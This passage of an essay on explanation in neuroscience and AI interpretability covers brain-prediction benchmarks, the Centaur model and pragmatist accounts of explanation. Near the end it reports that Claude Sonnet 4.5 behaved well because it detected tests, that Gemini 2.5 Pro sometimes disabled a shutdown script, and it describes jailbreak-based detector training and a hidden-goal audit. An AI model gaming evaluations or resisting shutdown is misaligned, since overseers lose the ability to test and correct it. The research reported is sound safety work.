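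Heterogeneity and complexity of interaction are harder to dismiss. A network might add most pairs of numbers by a general procedure but have memorised the answers for a few hundred common pairs. A researcher who values unification may treat the memorised cases as noise around a single algorithm, while one who values heterogeneity will look for a second mechanism and find it. A realist would reply that the network either has the second mechanism or doesn't, and that researchers can find out by intervening on the network. Longino could accept this reply and apply the same reasoning to the values on Kuhn's list. If heterogeneity is a guide to truth only for heterogeneous networks, then simplicity is a guide only for simple ones, and researchers need evidence about which kind of network they are studying before they rely on either value.

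## The dispute in cognitive science over whether prediction is explanation

Neuroscientists can intervene on a living brain only to a limited extent, so they often judge a model of it by how well it predicts recorded brain activity. Since the mid-2010s, the best predictors for several brain areas have been artificial neural networks trained on a task the animal also performs, such as recognising objects. Some researchers think that a network explains a brain area if it performs the task and predicts the activity. Others object that it only replaces one black box with another. Thompson illustrates this objection with hearing in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. If a network trained to classify sounds predicts activity in the auditory brain better than any hand-built model, researchers have better predictions, but they now have two systems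 they don't understand.

### Training a network on the animal's task

The programme began with vision. Primates recognise objects with the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that starts at V1, where many cells respond to edges, and passes through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Hand-built models predicted responses well in V1 but poorly in the later areas. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues used an approach they call goal-driven modelling. They chose a network with roughly as many layers as the stream has areas and trained it to sort photographs into object categories, without using any brain data. They then compared its layers with recordings from monkeys. Layers near the top best predicted responses in IT, and middle layers best predicted those in V4.

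Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, a two-part defence of the programme, list the comparisons that did worse, including untrained networks, shallower networks, layers that corresponded to other brain areas, and "ideal observers", which receive the object's category as an input. An ideal observer never makes a mistake, so perfect answers are not enough to predict IT. It seems to matter that the network has to work out the category from the pixels. Training does not account for all of the predictive success, because untrained networks with a good architecture often predict brain activity well above chance.

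Cao and Yamins want to show that these networks meet a version of Kaplan and Craver's requirement, described in the previous section, that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts of the mechanism. At first sight the networks fail. Their units don't fire in spikes, and the usual training procedure is probably not one that brains use. But Cao and Yamins point out that experimenters leave out details too, for example when they average a neuron's spikes into a rate. Experimenters also can't match neurons one to one between two monkeys, although they speak of both monkeys as having the same area IT. Cao and Yamins therefore add two conditions to the requirement:

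- The model must run. Given new images of the kind the animal sees, it must perform the task. A diagram with one box for each brain area fails this condition.
- Researchers must map the model onto an animal in the same way that they map one animal onto another. For V4 and IT, they usually write each neuron's activity in one monkey as a weighted sum of many neurons' activities in the other.

The second condition excludes some networks that get every answer right. In principle, a network with a single enormous internal layer can approximate whatever a deep network computes. But the kind of weighted sum that relates one monkey's brain to another's would not relate that layer to several successive brain areas.

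The argument depends on weighted sums being the right way to compare animals, and Cao and Yamins admit nobody has recorded enough neurons to be sure. They also suspect weighted sums are too permissive in places. IT contains patches where a large share of the neurons prefer faces. A weighted sum can change that share, so a model could predict the neurons well and still be wrong about the share.

### How to compute a brain-prediction score

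Brain-Score, a set of public benchmarks that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns these comparisons into numbers. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, describe the calculation. For IT, it goes as follows:

1. **Stimuli.** Monkeys look at 2,560 images while 168 electrodes record from IT, which gives one response per image for each electrode.
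2. **Network activity.** The network receives the same images, and the researchers save the activity of the units in the layer they have assigned to IT.
3. **Regression.** Using 90 per cent of the images, they find the weights aⱼ that bring the sum Σ aⱼuⱼ(x) as close as possible to an electrode's response to image x, where uⱼ(x) is the activity of unit j.
4. **Held-out prediction.** They keep those weights fixed, predict the responses to the other 10 per cent and compute the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They do this ten times.
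5. **Noise ceiling.** A neuron doesn't respond identically each time the animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. The researchers divide by the highest score that the noise allows. In an invented case, a correlation of 0.6 with a ceiling of 0.8 gives a score of 0.75.

The V1 and V2 benchmarks use 315 images of textures and about a hundred neurons each. A behavioural benchmark uses 240 images to compare which objects the network confuses with which objects primates confuse. Cao and Yamins would instead set the ceiling at the accuracy with which one animal's neurons predict another's, because they don't think a model should have to resemble a monkey more closely than another monkey does.

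Because the regression step can combine units, a network can score high even if none of its units matches a recorded neuron. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 when at least one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The XOR network that counts ones has no such unit, but its "sum" unit minus its "both" unit gives 0, 1, 1, 1 over the four inputs, so the network would get a perfect score for this neuron. It would do badly on a neuron that is active only when the left bit alone is 1, because each of its units responds identically to 1, 0 and 0, 1. A high score is therefore evidence that the network carries the same information as the brain area in a similar format.

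### From matching outputs to matching mechanisms

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to how researchers reason from such scores. Researchers argue that if a model works the way the brain does, its outputs will match the brain's, and that since the outputs match, the model works the way the brain does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The outputs could match even if the mechanisms differed, just as a quartz watch and a pendulum clock can show the same time. The first premise only justifies treating a mismatch in outputs as evidence against a match in mechanism.

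Most neuroscientists would probably answer that they are weighing evidence, not offering a proof. But the strength of that evidence depends on a second premise, that different mechanisms would probably not produce matching outputs. Cao and Yamins argue for this premise with Putnam's argument about miracles, described in the previous section. They think neural activity is as hard to predict by luck as the X-ray pattern that supported Watson and Crick's model of DNA, and they cite the failed comparisons as evidence.

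Their other argument is the contravariance principle, the idea that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. If brains and networks both have to solve the hard problem, they are more likely to solve it in similar ways, much as fins evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals. Cao and Yamins conclude that neuroscientists should study difficult, realistic tasks from the start, because a simplified task has too many solutions that are unlike the brain's.

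Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. The principle is then true by definition, as they say, but it is too weak to support their argument, because it doesn't show that the networks that solve a harder task resemble one another. If 1,000 networks solve B and only 10 of them solve A, those 10 could still include the two most dissimilar networks of the 1,000. Cao and Yamins call their strategy a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They expect the strategy to fail where a brain structure got its form from an accident of evolutionary history, and to work best when a network is only just large enough for its task.

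Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved results that address the gap. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns the activity of one into the activity of the other. The layers are strongly aligned if the individual units also match, apart from rescaling. Between one layer and the next, a typical network replaces every negative value with 0, so each unit has a kink at the point where it switches on. A linear map cannot remove a kink. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, the kinks have to line up, and so do the units that produce them. For a network that solves the task,

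share of matched units ≥ m / d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task forces any successful network of that design to use there. With invented numbers, if a task needs 40 units and the layer has 50, at least 80 per cent must match. If the layer has 4,000 units, the guarantee falls to 1 per cent. A second set of theorems concerns networks with almost no units to spare. If two of them solve a hard enough task and are weakly aligned at the last layer, they must also be aligned at the earlier ones.

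Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable. But the theorems assume that the two systems have similar layered designs, have few spare units and are already aligned somewhere, and it is unclear how well brains meet these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi also concede that it isn't obvious how strongly the observed alignment supports a claim of convergent evolution.

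Experiments on scale cast some doubt on the principle. If success at a hard task forces networks to resemble the brain, networks that perform better should also be better models of the brain, and for years they were. Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision networks, varying their design, size and amount of training data, and fitted curves to their scores for matching brain areas and behaviour. The table gives values calculated from the two curves. The score for brain areas levels off at 0.48, while the score for behaviour approaches 1.

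| Training computation (operations) | Brain areas | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.47 | 0.73 |

If the curves hold, networks will come to make the same mistakes as primates while their internal activity becomes hardly any more similar to that of primates, which is the situation Guest and Martin warn about. But the behavioural prediction relies on a lot of extrapolation. By the same formula, a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than any training run has used so far.

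Defenders of contravariance can reply that more computation doesn't make the task harder, since the networks were still sorting labelled photographs, and that larger networks have more units to spare. Both replies are consistent with what Cao and Yamins wrote in 2021, but they make the principle harder to test, because a defender can blame any disappointing score on a task that was too easy or a network that was too big. A fair test would need a measure of difficulty that researchers fix before they look at the brain data.

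Results for language models are mixed. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which covers nine participants and three families of models, reports that models with about 3 billion parameters predict brain activity about as well as those with 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion do worse. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that, across a wider range, alignment is still rising as models approach the top scores on standard tests. The two results may be compatible, because the first covers a narrow range of sizes.

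### Experiments that vary one factor

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), criticize the benchmarks. The images in a typical benchmark differ in many ways, so a network can predict the brain's response from the wrong feature. Suppose that in a set of photographs everything furry is shaped like an animal and everything shiny is shaped like a vehicle. A neuron that responds to animal shapes and a network unit that responds to fur will respond to the same pictures. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't reveal the difference, because fur and shape go together in those too, but a picture of a furry car would. Psychologists have run experiments of that kind for decades, changing one factor and holding the others constant, and Bowers and colleagues want models to account for the results.

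One of their examples closely resembles the furry car. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always identified this image as a cat, while standard networks trained on photographs mostly classified it as an elephant.

Another example is crowding. People can usually see whether the lower of two short vertical lines sits slightly to the left or right of the upper one. A square drawn around the lines makes this much harder when people see them from the corner of the eye. Adding more squares on either side makes the task easier again, apparently because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Adrien Doerig and colleagues found that standard feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, don't show this recovery, and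 that the extra squares act only as more clutter.

In a reply published with the article, Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so a failure counts against a particular network. The texture result fits this view, since Geirhos and colleagues made a network rely much more on shape by training it on pictures with scrambled surface textures. DiCarlo, Yamins and others replied that critics also need models that take images as input, and that everyone should score their models on a shared set of tests that experimenters can add their findings to. Lin (2023), in *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, expects the critique to lead to work that combines explanation with prediction rather than cause the field to abandon neural networks.

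*Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues, defends a similar position. They regard texture bias as a good objection to the claim that certain models explain how people categorise objects, but think the same models might still explain something else, such as the order of the processing stages. This is fair, but it leaves much of Bowers and colleagues' argument intact. If every network is a separate hypothesis, a high benchmark score supports only the network that earned it, and only to the extent that the benchmark could have distinguished that network from its rivals.

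Networks do pass some controlled tests. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, changes in the energy of the visual signal affected people and networks alike, though the paper notes that this similarity may come from the stimulus rather than from a shared mechanism. Failures can also mislead, by making networks seem less like people than they are. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined visual reasoning tasks that earlier researchers had thought required feedback connections. They found that the tasks might not require them, since more than one mechanism may be sufficient for a task.

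*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* goes further and recommends studying the differences between people and networks. It argues that systems can recognise objects in many ways, so success at the task is a poor test of a model. This reasoning conflicts directly with the contravariance principle.

### Centaur, a model of choices in many experiments

The same dispute has arisen in the study of decisions. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, argue that psychological theories are too narrow. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people make choices but not how they learn or plan. To build something more general, they gathered data from 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices, and wrote out each session in ordinary English. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model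 from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice, and called the result Centaur.

Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen in training better than the original language model did. In almost every experiment, it also did better than the models psychologists had built for that task. Predicting new participants in a familiar experiment is a fairly weak test, for the same reason that predicting held-out images from a familiar set is. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. They changed the story around a task, changed its structure by adding a third option, and tried logical reasoning, a kind of task the training data did not include. Centaur still predicted people's answers better than the original model did.

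Bowers and several colleagues responded with a paper whose title calls Centaur "a model without a theory". They accept that Centaur predicts people's choices but deny that this explains how people make them. They also looked at tasks where people have well-known limits and found that Centaur could recall far longer strings of digits than people can. Limited memory affects most of what people do, so a model of the mind without this limit probably reaches the same choices through a different process.

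Binz and colleagues answer the worry about theory in the original paper by using Centaur to find a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. A second language model proposed a strategy people might be following, and the researchers turned that strategy into a short formal model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the short model got wrong. These choices suggested that people were mixing two rules instead of switching between them. When the researchers revised the short model to mix the rules, it predicted about as well as Centaur and was still simple enough for anyone to read.

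In this procedure, Centaur works rather like a noise ceiling. It shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a theory still has to capture. The explanation comes from the short model, which is readable but covers only one experiment. Binz and colleagues wanted an account of the whole mind, but nobody can yet read Centaur, their general model.

### Whether an opaque model can give understanding

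Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that this is part of a wider pattern in which more accurate prediction leaves scientists with less understanding. She adapts a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, by which a theory or model is intelligible to scientists if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. An oracle that always gave the right number and nothing else would not meet this criterion, but a linear model of a visual neuron does. The model adds up the light in different parts of the scene, with positive weights in some places and negative weights in others, so scientists can see that more light in a positive region will increase the response.

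For a long time, scientists did not have to choose between prediction and explanation, because simple models predicted neural responses well as long as experimenters kept to simple stimuli and movements. Responses to natural scenes and during natural movement turned out to be much more complicated. Artificial networks predicted these responses far better, but the function a network has learned is spread across its weights, and nobody can work out what it is by inspecting them. Chirimuuta bases this claim on two cases, one from vision and one from the motor cortex, where engineers decode neural activity to control robotic limbs.

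She limits the claim to networks that represent the function neurons compute. Scientists use these networks because they can fit almost any function. She mostly exempts models like DiCarlo's, whose layers also represent brain anatomy, though she thinks the trade-off affects part of that work too.

Cao and Yamins, who are on the other side of the debate, give her a good example. A short formula, the Gabor filter, describes many V1 neurons as detectors for edges of a certain width and angle. Anyone who knows it can predict what would happen if V1 lost its detectors for vertical edges. An early layer of a trained network predicts V1 more accurately, but Cao and Yamins accept that it is harder to grasp. They think this loss is tolerable because the network explains something else, namely why V1 is the way it is. On their account, V1 responds as it does because later areas need its output to recognise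 objects. Researchers can test this by training networks on other tasks and checking whether the resemblance to V1 disappears.

The trade-off may also weaken with time. Intelligibility depends on what scientists know and are used to, as Chirimuuta accepts, and Thompson expects networks to become more intelligible as researchers develop tools for studying them. Thompson also warns against favouring explanations that are easy to grasp, since the true one may be complicated. Her disagreement with Chirimuuta here extends beyond networks: Thompson holds that an explanation's truth doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow it, while Chirimuuta thinks that understanding often comes from idealisations, which are useful partly because they are not literally true.

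Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it models, not the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. Doctors already have good evidence that a skin lesion's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies lesions can add to their understanding even though they can't follow its workings. There is no such evidence behind a network meant to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces, and learning how the network works would not provide it.

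Räz and Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that the answer depends on what "understanding" means. If it means having some grasp of a subject, they agree with Sullivan but consider the claim modest. If it means being able to explain why something happens, they think scientists do need to understand the network. In the skin example, a doctor may learn from the network that photographs contain enough information for a diagnosis. But the doctor needs to know what the network responds to in order to learn which features of a lesion indicate cancer and why the network judged a particular lesion harmless.

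The distinction also applies to the visual system. Suppose that networks trained to recognise objects predict IT much better than otherwise identical networks trained on something else. That is evidence that the demands of object recognition shaped IT. Researchers can obtain this evidence without examining the networks' internal workings, but they would need to examine them to learn from the networks how IT recognises objects.

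### What would turn a predictor into an explanation

How much evidence a model needs beyond accurate prediction depends on what scientists want to use it for. For a robotic limb, accurate decoding under the conditions of use is enough. To control a brain area, the model must also predict responses to stimuli unlike those it learned from. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tested this in 2019 by using a network to design artificial images that should drive chosen V4 sites harder than natural images do, and many of the images did. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on held-out photographs, because the researchers designed the images to test the model beyond familiar cases. It still doesn't establish that the network and the brain go through the same steps.

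Supporting that claim requires interventions on the steps. Colaço and colleagues describe one by Sexton and Love (2022), which resembles patching between a brain and a network. Sexton and Love translated recorded brain activity into the activity of a network's layers and measured how well the network then categorised images. If successive layers corresponded to successive brain areas, activity from an early area should have worked best in an early layer. Instead, even activity from early areas supported good performance only when it went into a late layer. This result counts against the orderly match between layers and areas that ordinary prediction scores had suggested. Researchers could also silence matching parts of a brain and a network and compare the errors, although tests on a microprocessor have shown that the effects of silencing can be misleading.

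Explaining why a brain area has the form it has requires comparing networks that differ only in the task they were trained on. If the aim is human understanding in Chirimuuta's sense, someone must be able to say, without running the model, roughly what it will do when conditions change. More accurate prediction alone doesn't provide this ability.

Because these requirements don't conflict, much of the dispute would end if each side stated its aim. Cao and Yamins, however, claim that a network that performs a hard enough task and predicts the neurons' responses is already a good abstract account of the mechanism. If they are right, the interventions should mostly confirm the scores, though Sexton and Love found a case where they did not.

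## The pragmatist view that an explanation is a tool for a purpose

Pragmatists judge an explanation partly by how well it serves its purpose, so two people with different purposes may need different explanations of the same network without either being wrong.

The best-known version of this view comes from van Fraassen. In *The Scientific Image*, he treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and divided the question into three parts. The topic is the fact to explain. The contrast class is the set of alternatives that the asker has in mind, of which only the topic is true. The relevance relation determines what sort of thing counts as a reason, such as a cause or a function. The wording of a question usually doesn't specify the contrast class or the relevance relation, so the context determines them.

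Suppose someone asks why the XOR network answers yes to 1, 0. If they want to know why it doesn't also answer yes to 0, 0, the reason is the sum unit, which is at 1 in one case and at 0 in the other. If they want to know why it doesn't also answer yes to 1, 1, the reason is the "both" unit, which is active only for 1, 1. Someone who asks how the network came to be this way has a different relevance relation in mind and needs the training history.

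Van Fraassen judged an answer by how probable it is given what people already know, how strongly it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer does better. None of this requires a description of the whole mechanism. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that his account counts too much as explanation. If any relation can be the relevance relation, the positions of the planets can explain the date of someone's death to an asker who believes in astrology. Van Fraassen had written that science decides which factors are candidates and that context only selects among them. Kitcher and Salmon pointed out that he then needs an objective account of relevance, which is what realists were looking for. The objection leaves room for a moderate pragmatism in which people's purposes select the question and the facts determine whether an answer is right.

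Angela Potochnik, also a philosopher of science, extended the argument to explanations that are partly false. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), she examines idealisations, which are assumptions that scientists make without regard to whether they are true, often knowing that they are false. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points, and biologists model populations as infinite. Potochnik argues that scientists have good reason to keep such assumptions even as their theories improve, because ignoring most causes helps them see a single causal pattern, and which pattern is worth seeing depends on their research.

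One example that fits her account is the network from the discussion of Longino, which adds most pairs of numbers by a general procedure but has memorised a few hundred answers. The explanation "it adds the two numbers" is false for the memorised pairs. A researcher studying how the network handles new sums can ignore those pairs, but one checking whether it could leak its training data cannot.

### Explanations for people affected by a decision

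Andrés Páez brought these ideas to explainable AI in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Philosophers usually require an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for many machine-learning models. He proposes aiming for understanding instead, which tolerates approximation. A simple model that approximates a complex one, such as a short decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, may be wrong in detail and still give a doctor or a loan officer a useful understanding of the network. The best simple model for this depends on who has to understand the network and why.

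In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends a similar position for judging whether an automated decision was justified. He argues that an explanation is often enough for this purpose if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs. People already accept this standard from one another. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed the vote, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a brain or a large network, so Zerilli thinks anyone who demands fuller explanations of networks than of people should give a special reason.

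Zerilli recommends what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The "beliefs" of a tool that scores prisoners for parole might include the rule "high risk if the offence is above category 8 and the offender is over 21". Someone who knew the tool's few rules could predict the score of an 18-year-old with a first offence in category 7. Such rules can be short. According to Zerilli, Dressel and Farid found that the output of a risk tool with 137 variables could be predicted from two of them, age and number of previous convictions. A short rule can also give someone enough reason to reject a decision. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and a person who knows this can dismiss its classification without examining the model's weights.

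Zerilli accepts that engineers who want to repair or improve a system must know more about its inner workings. But sometimes the missing knowledge is about something outside the system. For example, a model may associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Even a complete description of the model would not reveal this reason.

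A harder case for his view is a risk model that does not use race but does use criminal history and age, which are correlated with it. Zerilli says that an explanation citing race would be misleading to some degree but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. This seems right for an auditor looking for a discriminatory pattern. But it would mislead a prisoner who wants to contest a score, because changing only the race on the form would not change the score. Any standard based only on brevity and prediction will miss that the explanation is good for predicting scores but bad for intervening on them.

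### A formal version: explanations as stand-ins

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the pragmatist idea a statistical form that can express this difference. It defines an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in that people use to answer questions about the network. The title refers to neuroscientists who scanned a dead salmon and found apparently meaningful brain activity using a standard analysis. The paper reports similar false findings in a network with random weights.

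The questions are causal queries. Some concern only what the network does, such as its output for a given input. Others concern what it would do under an intervention. For a query q, let q(C) be the correct answer for the network C, and let Sₑ(q) be the answer according to the explanation e. The risk of e is its average error:

L(e) = E[ D(q(C), Sₑ(q)) ], with q drawn from μ.

Here μ is a distribution that determines how often each query comes up, and D measures how far apart two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk in a class ℰ of admissible explanations. Someone has to choose μ, ℰ and D, and each choice reflects a purpose or a value.

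| Choice | What it fixes | Purpose or value behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μ, the distribution of queries | Which questions matter, and how much | Whether people want to describe the network, predict it or control it |
| ℰ, the admissible class | The form of the explanation, such as circuits, rules or linear probes | Who will use the explanation, and how much complexity they can follow |
| D, the measure of discrepancy | How bad each wrong answer is | Which mistakes people most want to avoid |

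An invented example shows how much depends on μ. Explanation A is wrong on 2 per cent of prediction queries and 30 per cent of intervention queries. Explanation B is wrong on 10 per cent and 12 per cent. D counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. If a share p of the queries are about interventions, then in per cent

risk of A = 2(1 − p) + 30p = 2 + 28p

risk of B = 10(1 − p) + 12p = 10 + 2p.

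| Share of intervention queries | Risk of A | Risk of B | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.8% | 10.2% | A |
| about 31% | 10.6% | 10.6% | tie |
| 80% | 24.4% | 11.6% | B |

A company that only wants to forecast its chatbot's outputs should use A, while an engineer who plans to edit the network should use B.

The other two choices can also reverse the result. With 20 per cent intervention queries, A has the lower error, 7.6 to B's 10.4. If D counts wrong answers about interventions double because they do twice the damage, B has the lower error, 12.8 to A's 13.6. And if B has several hundred interacting parts, a researcher who admits only explanations that people can run through in their heads will exclude B before comparing any errors. The paper cites evidence that people can do this only for models with a handful of parts.

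The paper denies that a network has a single correct explanation, but it treats finding the best one as an objective problem once someone has fixed μ, ℰ and D. In the example, A's 30 per cent error on interventions is a fact about A and the network that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. This also resolves the problem of Kitcher and Salmon's astrologer, at least for networks, because D compares every answer with what the network does, however relevant someone thinks the planets are.

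A realist could accept the whole scheme and add that a wide enough range of interventions will identify the true mechanism. The paper allows this view, but points out that the realist then needs evidence that the queries single out one explanation.

Researchers already make these choices, usually by following convention. When they report a probe's accuracy, the queries involve no interventions, the admissible explanations are typically linear classifiers, and the discrepancy is classification error. When they report a circuit's faithfulness, the queries concern what happens when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The paper recommends stating these choices openly and reporting the risk of the best explanation found, because a high risk suggests that the admissible class contains no good explanation. It acknowledges that a researcher can still choose μ, ℰ and D so that a favourite explanation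 wins, but readers would at least be able to see this.

The framework gives little attention to whether anyone understands the result, which is Páez's central concern. It sets aside studies of what users learn from an explanation because those studies measure people rather than fidelity to the system. It therefore accounts for understanding only indirectly, through the limits on ℰ.

### Testing sparse autoencoders by their use

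Many interpretability researchers have moved towards pragmatism for practical reasons, in large part because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually rated an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed a network's activity with a given number of active features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to distrust that measure. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

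In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a different test. They reasoned that if autoencoders find the concepts a network uses, the autoencoders should help with some task that people care about for other reasons. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests in an unfamiliar form. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get round a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The researchers then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

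Smith and colleagues compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe on the network's activity. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used only one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed about half of this gap.

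Smith and colleagues had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to work better on new prompts because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training prompts. It did worse, partly because the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information. When they trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activity, its score fell by about 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, compared with 0.002 on familiar ones.

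The features could still be real despite this result. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the network uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because the linear probe benefited from data that an autoencoder had helped to clean. One autoencoder feature had responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team then removed such giveaways from the data.

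A single task might have suited autoencoders badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets, under four conditions in which ordinary probes should struggle: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, beat the autoencoder probes on average in all four. The autoencoder probes did win on some datasets, but adding them to a toolbox of standard methods did not consistently improve on the standard methods alone.

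Even some apparent successes had simpler alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that classified sentences as grammatical or not about as accurately as the labels in a well-known dataset, which exposed how many of those labels were wrong. But standard methods could also detect poor labels. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a good competing method.

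Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the tests mostly measured the wrong use. Anyone who already knows which concept they want can collect examples and train a probe. An autoencoder needs no such examples, so it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, like the question marks. In the stand-in framework, they are recommending a different μ. Their distinction fits most of the evidence, but Kantamneni and colleagues also used simpler methods to find accidental patterns in datasets, so claims about discovery, like claims about detection, need to be tested against strong alternative methods.

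### The pragmatic programme and its reception

Smith and colleagues' team made research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team, which Neel Nanda leads, said it had also given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. The team now wants each project to serve a "North Star", an intermediate goal that matters for the safety of future AI. Each project should also have a proxy task, a problem in today's models on which success would be real evidence of progress. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and moving to complicated ones only if those fail.

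The team's main example is from 2025, when Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the usual tests for misaligned behaviour (roughly, harmful conduct that its developers don't want). The rate of such behaviour fell unexpectedly to zero. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a single pair of contrasting prompts, computed the difference in the network's activity between them, and subtracted this "steering vector" to weaken the detection. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the vector, and nobody needed a full account of how the model detected tests.

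The example supports the programme, but it also shows how ignorance of the mechanism could mislead researchers. Google DeepMind notes that if the vector also carried something related to misalignment, subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, though the company thinks this unlikely here. The 8 per cent is informative only if the researchers are right about what the vector does. The case also weakens Zerilli's premise that machine-learning systems are too simple to have hidden motives, from which he concluded that their apparent rules are a safe guide to what they will do. This was reasonable for the classifiers he discussed, but rules inferred from a model's behaviour in tests may not hold outside them.

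In another project, the DeepMind team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. This fits van Fraassen's account well, because the team wanted to know whether the model was confused or resisting shutdown, and changing the prompt was enough to distinguish the two.

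It is hard to tell how many researchers have followed, and the DeepMind team admits that it can't easily tell how the rest of the field divides its time. By the end of 2025, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues count it as one of six orientations, alongside an "ambitious" one that still aims at complete mechanistic understanding. Lindsey's team takes a similar approach but prefers to explore freely first, because it worries that a fixed target would narrow the search too early. It finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of sparse autoencoders, in the same month as the programme.

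Within days of the announcement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the older goal. One reader commented that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and that choosing research by its expected impact would have led them away from their discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many people already do, because they enjoy it. The two sides disagree about how to divide effort, and both could be right about the value of their own work.

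### When usefulness misleads

A more basic objection is that researchers may choose a task that is too easy and mistake success at it for progress. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie. The team also criticises a test it otherwise admires, in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it. The searchers had a dataset that included some of the documents used to instil the goal, so some solutions amounted to cleverly searching the dataset for suspicious text.

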